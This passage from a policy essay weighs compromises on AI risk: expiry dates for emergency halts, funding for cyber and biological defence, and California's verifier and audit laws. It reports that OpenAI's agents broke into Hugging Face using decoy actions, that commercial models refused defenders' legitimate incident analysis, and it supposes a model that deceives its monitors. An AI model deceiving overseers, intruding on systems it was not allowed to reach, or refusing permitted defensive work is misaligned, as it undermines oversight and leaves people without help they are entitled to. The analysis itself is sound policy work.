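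| 8 May to 8 July | 60% | 261 | 60 | 175 |
| 8 July to 8 September | 70% | 305 | 70 | 131 |
| 8 September to 8 November, and every two months after | 80% | 348 | 80 | 88 |

With 259 seats in the new House, the Democrats could extend the halt by themselves in March, but they would need two Republican votes in May, 46 in July and 89 in September. Well before the end of the year, a few dozen members who distrusted the officials involved, or who had the developer's data centre in their districts, could decide whether the halt continued.

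The surveillance votes of 2026 suggest that such a coalition can lose its majority within weeks. In April, 70% of the representatives voting supported the extension of Section 702. Six weeks later, only 48% voted to extend the same surveillance. A renewal that most members would support can also fail because the House is not in session. With a one-week limit, the June order against Anthropic would have lapsed on 19 June, while the House was away until 23 June.

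### A danger that doesn't pass

Ackerman designed his scheme for the period after an attack, when the state needs to find the attackers and prevent a second strike. After some months it has either done so or can return to ordinary policing. A model's ability to attack power grids does not fade over those months, and other developers will probably have caught up by then. If Congress asks only whether the ability is still dangerous, the answer will be yes every time. Congress will then either renew the halt indefinitely, as presidents have done with the Iran emergency, or let it lapse while the danger remains.

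It is better to ask what the halt still prevents. In the example, if open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, someone will publish the weights of a comparable model between July and October 2027. After that, criminals can use the open model, and keeping the closed one off mainly deprives the people who defend power grids of its help. The rising vote shares would fit this timetable quite well, since the 70% vote falls in July and the 80% vote in September. A temporary halt could therefore give defenders the adaptation buffer that Toner describes and end when it is no longer useful.

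This works only if defenders use the time. Each extension could depend on a public account of what they had repaired since the last one and what they still needed to do. Congress could then judge their progress as well as the danger, and a government that had wasted the first two months would find it harder to get another two. As with delayed releases, a foreign developer could still cut that time short by publishing a similar model.

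An expiry date is harder to set when the danger is loss of control. If a model deceives its monitors, the danger ends when its developer corrects it, which might take a week or might never happen. Another company's release would not make this model safer. Under Ackerman's schedule, 21 senators could put it back into service in September 2027 even if the fault remained. A rule that ended the halt when the model passed an agreed test would suit this danger better than a fixed date, but the decentralizing camp could reasonably object that whoever wrote the test could make it impossible to pass.

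Letting emergency powers lapse matters far more for open weights than for a hosted model. If Congress lets a halt on a hosted model expire and the model then helps someone attack a hospital, the government can order the company to switch it off again. But once a ban on publishing weights expires, the developer can publish them the same day, and nobody can recall them. Ackerman could favour letting emergency powers lapse when a legislature was divided because the state could always declare a new emergency. That reasoning holds for models a company still controls, but not for the publication of weights.

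One solution is to use the emergency order only as a bridge to ordinary law. Officials could halt a model for, say, 30 days while they presented their evidence to a court, which would judge it under a published standard. If the court agreed, the restriction would continue under ordinary law, with regular review. If not, the halt would end, and officials could not impose another without new evidence. This is close to Anthropic's provisional measure. Congress would not have to keep treating a lasting danger as a temporary crisis, and the executive could not extend its own order.

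The expiry date would limit how long officials could act before having to justify themselves, but the two camps would still have to agree on the published standard for what counts as a justification, and the United States has none. Rozenshtein drew a similar lesson from the June order and called on Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Without them, a judge would have to decide how much risk is acceptable or defer to the officials who had ordered the halt.

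An expiry date would also give no say to most of the people the June order affected. Fable's users in Europe lost access because of an American decision, which some European lawmakers called a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own AI. A vote in Congress would not reassure Europeans, since they cannot vote for its members. Hardware that several governments can halt only jointly, which a later section covers, would partly address this problem.

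Governments can also avoid expiry dates by making informal requests instead of issuing orders. In late June, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners because the administration had asked it to. Sam Altman said publicly that he did not think the process was optimal, but there was no order that could lapse and no decision that OpenAI could easily challenge in court. Such requests carry more weight after the shutdown of Fable. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. A sunset clause that covered only formal orders would give officials a reason to rely on requests, so the law would also have to make them record any request to withhold a model and count the expiry period from that day.

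## Public and private money for cyber defence

A halt or a delayed release protects people only if someone uses the time to repair vulnerable software. Of the possible compromises, the two camps probably disagree least about paying for those repairs, because repaired software resists attackers no matter who controls the most capable models. The US government and the leading AI companies have both paid for such work, but on different terms.

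### Defence without a protector

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a theory for this kind of spending in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He feared that AI might wipe out humanity, and that a small elite might use it to rule permanently. He complained that many plans to prevent extinction meant "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He called his alternative d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential, meaning that society should speed up protective technologies more than dangerous ones.

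Buterin thinks the ease of defence affects how people are governed. Mountains made Switzerland hard to invade, which helped it leave most power with its cantons. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may stay in charge for good. Similarly, he thinks more secure computers give a government less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers.

His second essay, *d/acc* (2025), calls for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Both camps can support such technology because it gives the centralizing camp protection against foreign developers, thieves and anyone else outside an agreement, and it doesn't require the licensing board that the decentralizing camp opposes.

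It isn't always clear which technologies qualify as defensive. Buterin wants tools that work better for protecting than for destroying. Sandboxes, which confine a program so that a break-in cannot spread, meet that standard, as does formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program follows its specification. A system that finds flaws may not, since a criminal can run it on someone else's software. The camps can therefore agree to pay for repairs but disagree about who should have the tools that find the flaws.

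Critics argued that d/acc may have too little time to build its defences if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this criticism especially convincing. In response, he proposed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to pause computing hardware (covered in a later section).

### Why software needs public money

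Open-source code makes up an estimated 70–90% of modern software, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, and small teams with little money maintain many of the most important components. Suppose a security review of one component costs $100,000 and would save each of 1,000 companies $1,000. The review would save ten times its cost. No single company will spend $100,000 to save $1,000, but a government can pay for the review on everyone's behalf.

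Buterin favours public funding but worries that officials may reward insiders. If the public chooses instead, well-known apps tend to get funded, while the hidden components they rely on get nothing. He proposes deep funding, in which jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a third program. Each juror answers only a small random sample of the questions. Competing AI models estimate the remaining answers, and the final result gives most weight to the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers.

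### DARPA's contest

The US government funded work on cyber defence through a prize competition, the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a health research agency. Teams built systems that use language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes these systems as fully autonomous. The organizers planted flaws in the code, so they knew what there was to find. A system earned points for proving that a flaw existed, patching it quickly, and correctly assessing reports of possible bugs.

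DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems analysed 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

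The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java and six in C. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* records 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for those in C. That makes the result less impressive for some of the most important software, because many operating systems are written in C.

DARPA's widely quoted cost of about $152 per task covers any success that scored points, such as a proof, a patch or an assessment of a bug report, so it is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That figure is high partly because seven teams worked separately on the same code. It still compares well with the rewards companies offer for bug reports, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

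Before the final, DARPA put the prizes for the whole contest at more than $29 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each added $350,000 in model credits. In return for public money, the teams had to publish their systems as open source. Four did so on the day of the announcement, and the other three were to follow within weeks.

Anyone, including attackers, can now download these systems. But users must supply a language model to run them, so they may still depend on a company with a closed model unless an open-weight model is good enough.

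After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on critically important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the offer ended in March 2026. That is at most $17,000 in prize money per vulnerability. But software still needs maintenance every year after a contest ends. The German government has provided more lasting funding since 2022, paying for work on widely used open-source components through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency.

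### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

The companies promise far larger sums. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and about $4 million for open-source security, according to Value the Markets' *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*.

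Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the help of an older Anthropic model.

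OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, admits many more organizations. The company introduced it in May 2026 and later split it into two tiers, as TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reported. Daybreak Blue offers verified defenders OpenAI's general models for common security work, while Daybreak Red offers approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive tasks. By September OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organizations and workspaces.

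In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to defenders with little money, starting in the United States. It gives priority to water and electricity utilities, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It also offers training and technical help, which a small utility may need as much as an AI model.

DARPA's prizewinners get cash, while OpenAI's billion is mostly subsidized use of its own products, at prices it sets itself, so the two amounts are not comparable. OpenAI wants defenders to use up the subsidy within six months, by about March 2027. A utility that has built its security work around Daybreak by then may have to start paying for it or find a replacement.

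OpenAI separately lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security. It does part of this work with Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in DARPA's contest. By November 2026 the effort covered 65 projects. It had found 1,885 possible issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458.

Nearly all these results come from the companies themselves. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, because describing them would help attackers. But until it publishes the details, outsiders have to take most of its results on trust.

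### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how many high- or critical-severity flaws had reached each stage by 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
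| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Part of the explanation is that many reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Volunteer maintainers were also overloaded. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly.

By September the backlog had grown. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings of all severities, about a tenth of which had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. At the pace of those five months, Anthropic would need about four more years to report the rest.

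Many of the unreported findings may not matter much. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his count from the public ledger.

Maintainers have accepted patches for about a quarter of the issues OpenAI identified, while fewer than 2% of Anthropic's findings have led to a patch, even by the dashboard's higher count. OpenAI may have done better because it sends tested patches as well as reports and works with far fewer projects. Companies can patch their own code even faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

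Even a patch that is available protects nobody until users install it. Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017, but when the WannaCry worm exploited that flaw 59 days later, it still spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in England. Verizon's 2024 review of data breaches estimated that, once patches were available, organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to exploit.

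A published patch can increase the danger for people who delay installing it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI also makes it easier to exploit the flaw once it is found. For example, GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working attacks on 360 known Linux kernel flaws.

A simple sum shows how the delays combine. Suppose that attackers will find a flaw as soon as they have the same tool as defenders. Then:

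exposure = time to verify + time to patch + time to install − defenders' head start

If verifying a flaw takes one week, patching it two and installing the patch eight, and attackers and defenders get the tool on the same day, users are exposed for 11 weeks. A better tool doesn't shorten this, because both sides find the flaw sooner. Giving defenders the tool seven weeks early reduces the exposure to four weeks. Cutting installation from eight weeks to one has the same effect without withholding the tool from anyone.

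Helping organizations install security updates faster seems an especially good use of public money for a compromise between centralizing and decentralizing approaches. Utilities and hospitals need staff to test updates, and many need to replace equipment that no longer receives them. Under Buterin's liability proposal, owners could also be liable if an AI hijacked their equipment to carry out a catastrophic attack, which would give every owner a reason to secure their systems. But a small water company could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so liability would probably work best alongside a subsidy.

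In the long run, defenders have some advantages, since they can scan their code before releasing it and one patch can protect every user. Anthropic expects software to become much safer once developers routinely scan their code this way, but considers the period before then risky. Findings from Firefox suggest that this period could be long. After Mozilla had fixed the 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, GPT-6 Cyber still found dozens of serious ones. Some of these may be in newer code, but each stronger model may also find flaws that earlier models missed.

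### The Hugging Face defence

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whose AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's security team then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to determine what the agents had reached, which credentials they had touched and which actions were decoys.

To analyse the record, the team had to give a model real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the commercial models the team tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

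The team ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the credentials in the record inside the company. The work took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

People drew different lessons from this. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models allow such work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the former White House adviser, concluded that American models should have no limits on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. The disclosure was more cautious, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack and denying that the episode was an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

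Vetted access might have solved the problem for defenders who got approval before an attack began. In May Anthropic had begun a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals, and OpenAI had launched Daybreak. But approval doesn't guarantee that the model will be available. The June export order had cut off every customer's access to Fable for more than two weeks, for reasons unrelated to how most of them used it.

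The episode also suggests that useful defence doesn't always require the most dangerous model. GLM-5.2 was far weaker at attacking than the leading closed models in the joint British and American tests, but it could still analyse a serious intrusion. A rule that allowed open release below a capability threshold would therefore have left Hugging Face with the model it needed, though analysing more sophisticated attacks may require stronger models.

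Hugging Face remains partly dependent on others even with GLM-5.2. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese model helped an American company against an American one. Nobody can withdraw the copy Hugging Face already has, but China's draft export controls could stop it from getting the next version.

### Who gets the tools first

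The camps still disagree about who should have the strongest tools for finding flaws. Anthropic argued in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Giving it to selected defenders first creates the kind of adaptation buffer Toner proposed. Delangue, who runs a company whose business depends on open models, replies that attackers already use AI agents without safeguards and that open models are the fastest way to equip every defender.

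Each approach leaves some defenders worse off. Glasswing's early partners included some of the world's richest companies. Ordinary users benefit when those companies repair shared software, but a hospital outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview to check its own systems. With open release, the hospital gets the model at the same time as its attackers, and if it lacks the staff and hardware to run it, the attackers gain more from the release than the hospital does.

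Restricted access also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender, and for now the companies do. The organizations OpenAI has approved for defensive work include defence and law enforcement bodies, but some military and police agencies also break into computers as part of their job. This matters most to people who worry that governments will use AI to dominate their citizens.

Some of the disagreement would disappear if developers shared patches with everyone at the same time and withheld only the flaw-finding tools for a fixed period. During that period, a public body could give defenders access to the tools under published criteria, with a right of appeal, so that a small maintainer had the same chance as a bank. It could also pay for access to more than one company's model, so that defenders would be less exposed if one model became unavailable. But those in the decentralizing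 camp who fear the state more than the companies would object to a government list of approved defenders.

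## Public money for defence against biological attack

Defences against disease need factories, buildings and trained staff, so governments cannot distribute them as quickly as a software patch. In the second half of its June 2026 framework, Anthropic asks governments to start building them now. The first half would regulate a few large developers, but the defences would protect people even from an attacker who used a stolen model, a foreign one or no AI at all.

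### Thirteen measures

Anthropic arranges its biological measures in three layers:

- **Prevention:** update laboratory safety rules that predate modern genetic engineering; extend them to privately funded research and vet people who handle the most dangerous pathogens; screen orders for synthetic DNA; and assign more police and intelligence staff to people seeking biological weapons.
- **Detection:** build surveillance that can spot an unfamiliar pathogen, and forensic laboratories that can trace an attack to its source.
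- **Preparedness:** strengthen public health services and rehearse for a severe outbreak; stockpile respirators; clean indoor air; use AI to develop treatments faster; fund antiviral drugs that work against many viruses; prepare to make new vaccines quickly; and require a public review after every major incident.

Anthropic wants laboratories to look for any unfamiliar pathogen that is spreading, for example by sequencing the genetic material in sewage, rather than test only for one known illness as ordinary disease testing does. Filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light can slow the spread of an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. Reusable respirators can also protect their wearers at that stage, and Anthropic wants them for essential workers.

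A vaccine has to match the disease, so a government cannot stockpile one against an unknown virus. But it can pay in advance for adaptable factories, stores of ingredients and plans for clinical trials.

Anthropic doesn't say how much these measures would cost. One of the larger recent commitments is to the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The companies' cyber programmes consisted largely of credits for their own models, so some of the £200 million may not be cash. The lab will use AI to speed up research on medicines and vaccines, and work to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

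Credits would not buy most of what Anthropic lists. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* acknowledges that resilience also depends on public health institutions, laboratories and manufacturing capacity. Companies have little reason to stockpile respirators for the general public, because a stockpile earns nothing until there is an outbreak.

### Why Amodei expects attackers to be faster

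In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei worried that capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, using widely available materials. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how slow defence can be. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* quotes an essay from that January in which he explained that defence is slow because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, vaccinate people and treat the sick.

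In a passage from the essay in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible. But he worries that a small risk adds up across millions of people and several years, until a major attack with millions of casualties becomes a serious possibility. For example, a 5% chance of such an attack each year would add up to about a 23% chance over five years.

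The argument depends on how much a model can help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. If an untrained person still fails with good written advice, an attacker also needs years of training or an expert accomplice.

### The novice trial

The best evidence that physical work remains an obstacle comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus, using harmless materials.

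In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance. Forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success less likely with AI) to 2.62.

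So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. Participants also had a fixed number of hours, a limit an attacker would not face. But they worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt.

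The result is also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Some of the novices' failures therefore came from mistakes that newer models may not make. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is not known whether novices would now succeed.

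Tests on a computer are much more worrying. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI answered about four times as accurately as novices without it. The laboratory trial is therefore reassuring only as long as people who can answer the questions still find it much harder to do the work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, because they think the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

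Another trial would cost little compared with the defences. The first cost $1.9 million, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), whose author worked on the trial and would like to see one about every six months, which would cost $3.8 million a year at that price. But four new frontier models came out while the first trial was running. The post also notes that regular trials work only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so the plan wouldn't work for models with open weights.

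### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs the physical DNA, and usually buys it. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. Screening takes place at a small number of manufacturers and doesn't restrict what people do on their own computers, so it might appeal to people who dislike controls on AI models.

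Even a well-supported defence can be slow to arrive, as the history of screening shows. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts with 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By the mid-2000s, private organizations had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. In June 2026 screening was still voluntary in the United States, because the Trump administration had revoked its predecessor's rules without replacing them (*Five Things*, 2026).

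The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

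Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that don't screen orders. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening, and support for a legal requirement is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter for a requirement in June, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a business case for universal screening in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

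Screening may also become less effective while Congress debates it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says that tools which check orders against fixed lists will probably miss some AI-designed agents. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds this work and helped pay for the novice trial, still considers screening worthwhile but is preparing for it to become less robust. Its *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) says that, as far as the charity's staff can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines that print DNA inside laboratories. Filling that gap will take time as well as money, because someone has to find and train the people.

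### Months of warning, years of building

Suppose a closed model that could give novices substantial help with a biological attack first appears on 1 January 2027. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a gap called the adaptation buffer, a similar model becomes available for anyone to download between May and August.

The screening dates below come from the American policy, NTI's proposal and Sentinel Bio's target. They assume that Congress passes a law by March 2027 and that the Commerce Department takes the full year NTI would give it to write the rules. For the other defences, the table assumes two years from the day the closed model appears. Anthropic says only that the most important of these take "years to build", and two years is the shortest period that fits that description.

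| Defence | Ready | Delay after the open model appears |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for US federal grantees | October 2027 | 2 to 5 months |
| Screening rules for all US suppliers | March 2028 | 7 to 10 months |
| Screening by more than 80% of suppliers | 2030 | More than 2 years |
| Early-warning surveillance | January 2029 | 17 to 20 months |
| Respirator stockpiles | January 2029 | 17 to 20 months |
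| Cleaner air in critical buildings | January 2029 | 17 to 20 months |
| Capacity to make new vaccines quickly | January 2029 | 17 to 20 months |

None of the defences is ready in time. A government would have had to start in May 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, to have the defences that take two years in place by May 2027. Respirators will probably come sooner than cleaner indoor air, because a government can buy them as soon as factories can make them but has to improve the air one building at a time. Even with vaccine factories in place, making and distributing the right vaccine would take further time after an attack.

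If the physical obstacles delayed a successful attack until a year after the open model appeared, the danger would begin between May and August 2028. The American screening rules would then be in time, and the two-year defences would be five to eight months late instead of 17 to 20. The novice trial makes such a delay plausible for models from mid-2025, but gives little reason to count on it for a 2027 model.

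Amodei's claim that defence takes years is therefore mainly a reason to begin early. Acting before anyone has proved the danger is easier to justify here than with most AI rules, because disease surveillance, clean air and vaccine factories help against natural outbreaks and ordinary disease even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon.

### Which measures need central control

Both camps can support public spending now on cleaner air, respirators, antiviral drugs, vaccine capacity and stronger public health services. These measures fit Buterin's d/acc, since air filters in a hospital, for example, give the government no new power over patients. Governments would still decide where to spend the money and who gets scarce supplies first, but political disputes over such decisions are familiar.

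Screening needs a central authority to work. Under the new American policy, NIST maintains the list of suspicious sequences, and screening tools report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Sentinel Bio aims, among other things, to keep it uncertain which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. That makes sense against attackers, but it also makes the system harder for outsiders to check. A biologist without a university post might struggle to pass the customer check, much like a hobbyist applying for restricted model weights. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) identifies regulatory capture as a risk, so Howard's complaint about licensing boards applies to DNA as well. A right of appeal and outside tests of the screening tools would help, and the policy already has NIST test the tools.

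Disease surveillance could also be used to track people if it tested named patients or travellers, whereas a sewage sample from a whole district reveals little about any one resident. The decentralizing camp could reasonably ask for pooled samples, short retention limits for human genetic data, and local control of the laboratories. Anthropic's proposal to monitor people who seek biological weapons is harder to limit in this way, because police and intelligence agencies have to investigate individuals.

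Public funding does not settle whether to publish the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon. Better defences would reduce the harm from a mistaken release and, as in the gpt-oss case, could justify a higher threshold for open release. But in the example above, the open model arrives before any of these defences. A developer deciding in May 2027 would have to judge the model against the defences in place then, and someone would still have to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable.

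## Several independent verifiers instead of one regulator

Someone has to check a developer's claims about the risk that remains after all these defences. Howard expects that a single public regulator doing this would become too powerful or end up serving the industry. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed dividing the work among competing private overseers that the government supervises.

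### How a regulatory market works

The proposal has four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organizations apply for a licence to regulate by showing that their methods would achieve that outcome.
3. Every company in the field has to buy oversight from a licensed organization, but it can choose which one and can switch.
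4. The government checks the results and withdraws licences from overseers that fall short.

Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. Under their scheme, governments would still decide how much risk to accept, and private overseers would compete to find cheaper and better ways of keeping companies within that limit. England and Wales have a similar arrangement for lawyers, in which one public board oversees several professional regulators.

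The scheme is harder to apply to catastrophic risks than to cars. A government can compare car verifiers by counting crashes, but it can't wait for a pandemic to find out that a verifier was careless. It would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise it is presumed to lack.

### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that include parts of this idea. SB 813 creates a class of approved verifiers, called independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally.

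SB 813 was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, according to the bill versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney then turned it into an AI bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit, as the source of the proposal.

| | 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | The Attorney General, for renewable three-year terms | The state's Government Operations Agency, under criteria due by January 2028 |
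| What verifiers do | Certify AI models and applications, and withdraw certificates | Assess risks, without issuing any official certificate |
| Effect in a lawsuit over harm | Certification is a defence against liability | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

The first draft of the AI legislation would have let a developer defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by pointing to its certificate. The law firm Pillsbury called this defence powerful. A later draft weakened it to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The enacted law contains neither the defence nor the presumption.

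Protection from lawsuits would have given developers a strong reason to pay for a voluntary certificate. But careless developers would have benefited most from that protection, so they would have looked hard for a lenient verifier. By dropping the protection, legislators reduced both the demand for verification and the incentive to seek out lenient verifiers.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a person, company, university or nonprofit to apply for approval as a verifier. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider their expertise and independence. Its procedures for suspending a verifier must cover misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. A verifier may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

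The law also does not define the safety standard. The mid-2026 version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced standards for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted version has no commission. Instead, the agency will consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

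AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting such an audit. They must pay a fee and describe their methods, but they don't have to pass a test of competence.

An earlier version of SB 813 defined these audits as checks on whether the model itself met minimum requirements for safety or reliability. California already requires large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, so an auditor could now confirm that a developer had followed its framework without testing whether the framework was adequate.

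The independence rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) are stricter for developers' former staff who become auditors than for auditors who go to work for developers. Someone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months after leaving the developer before auditing it. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, but may take one as soon as the audit ends, because legislators removed a 12-month wait. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

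The auditor must give its report to the developer and list anything it could not examine. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so a developer could keep an unfavourable one private unless another law required its release.

### Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators

Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so auditors there will not have to rely on developers volunteering. But who chooses the auditor matters more when every developer has to buy an audit.

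An annual audit may also come too late. An auditor who came once a year could easily have missed the four weeks between OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies. They could observe models during training and testing, a stage the EU's rules may not cover.

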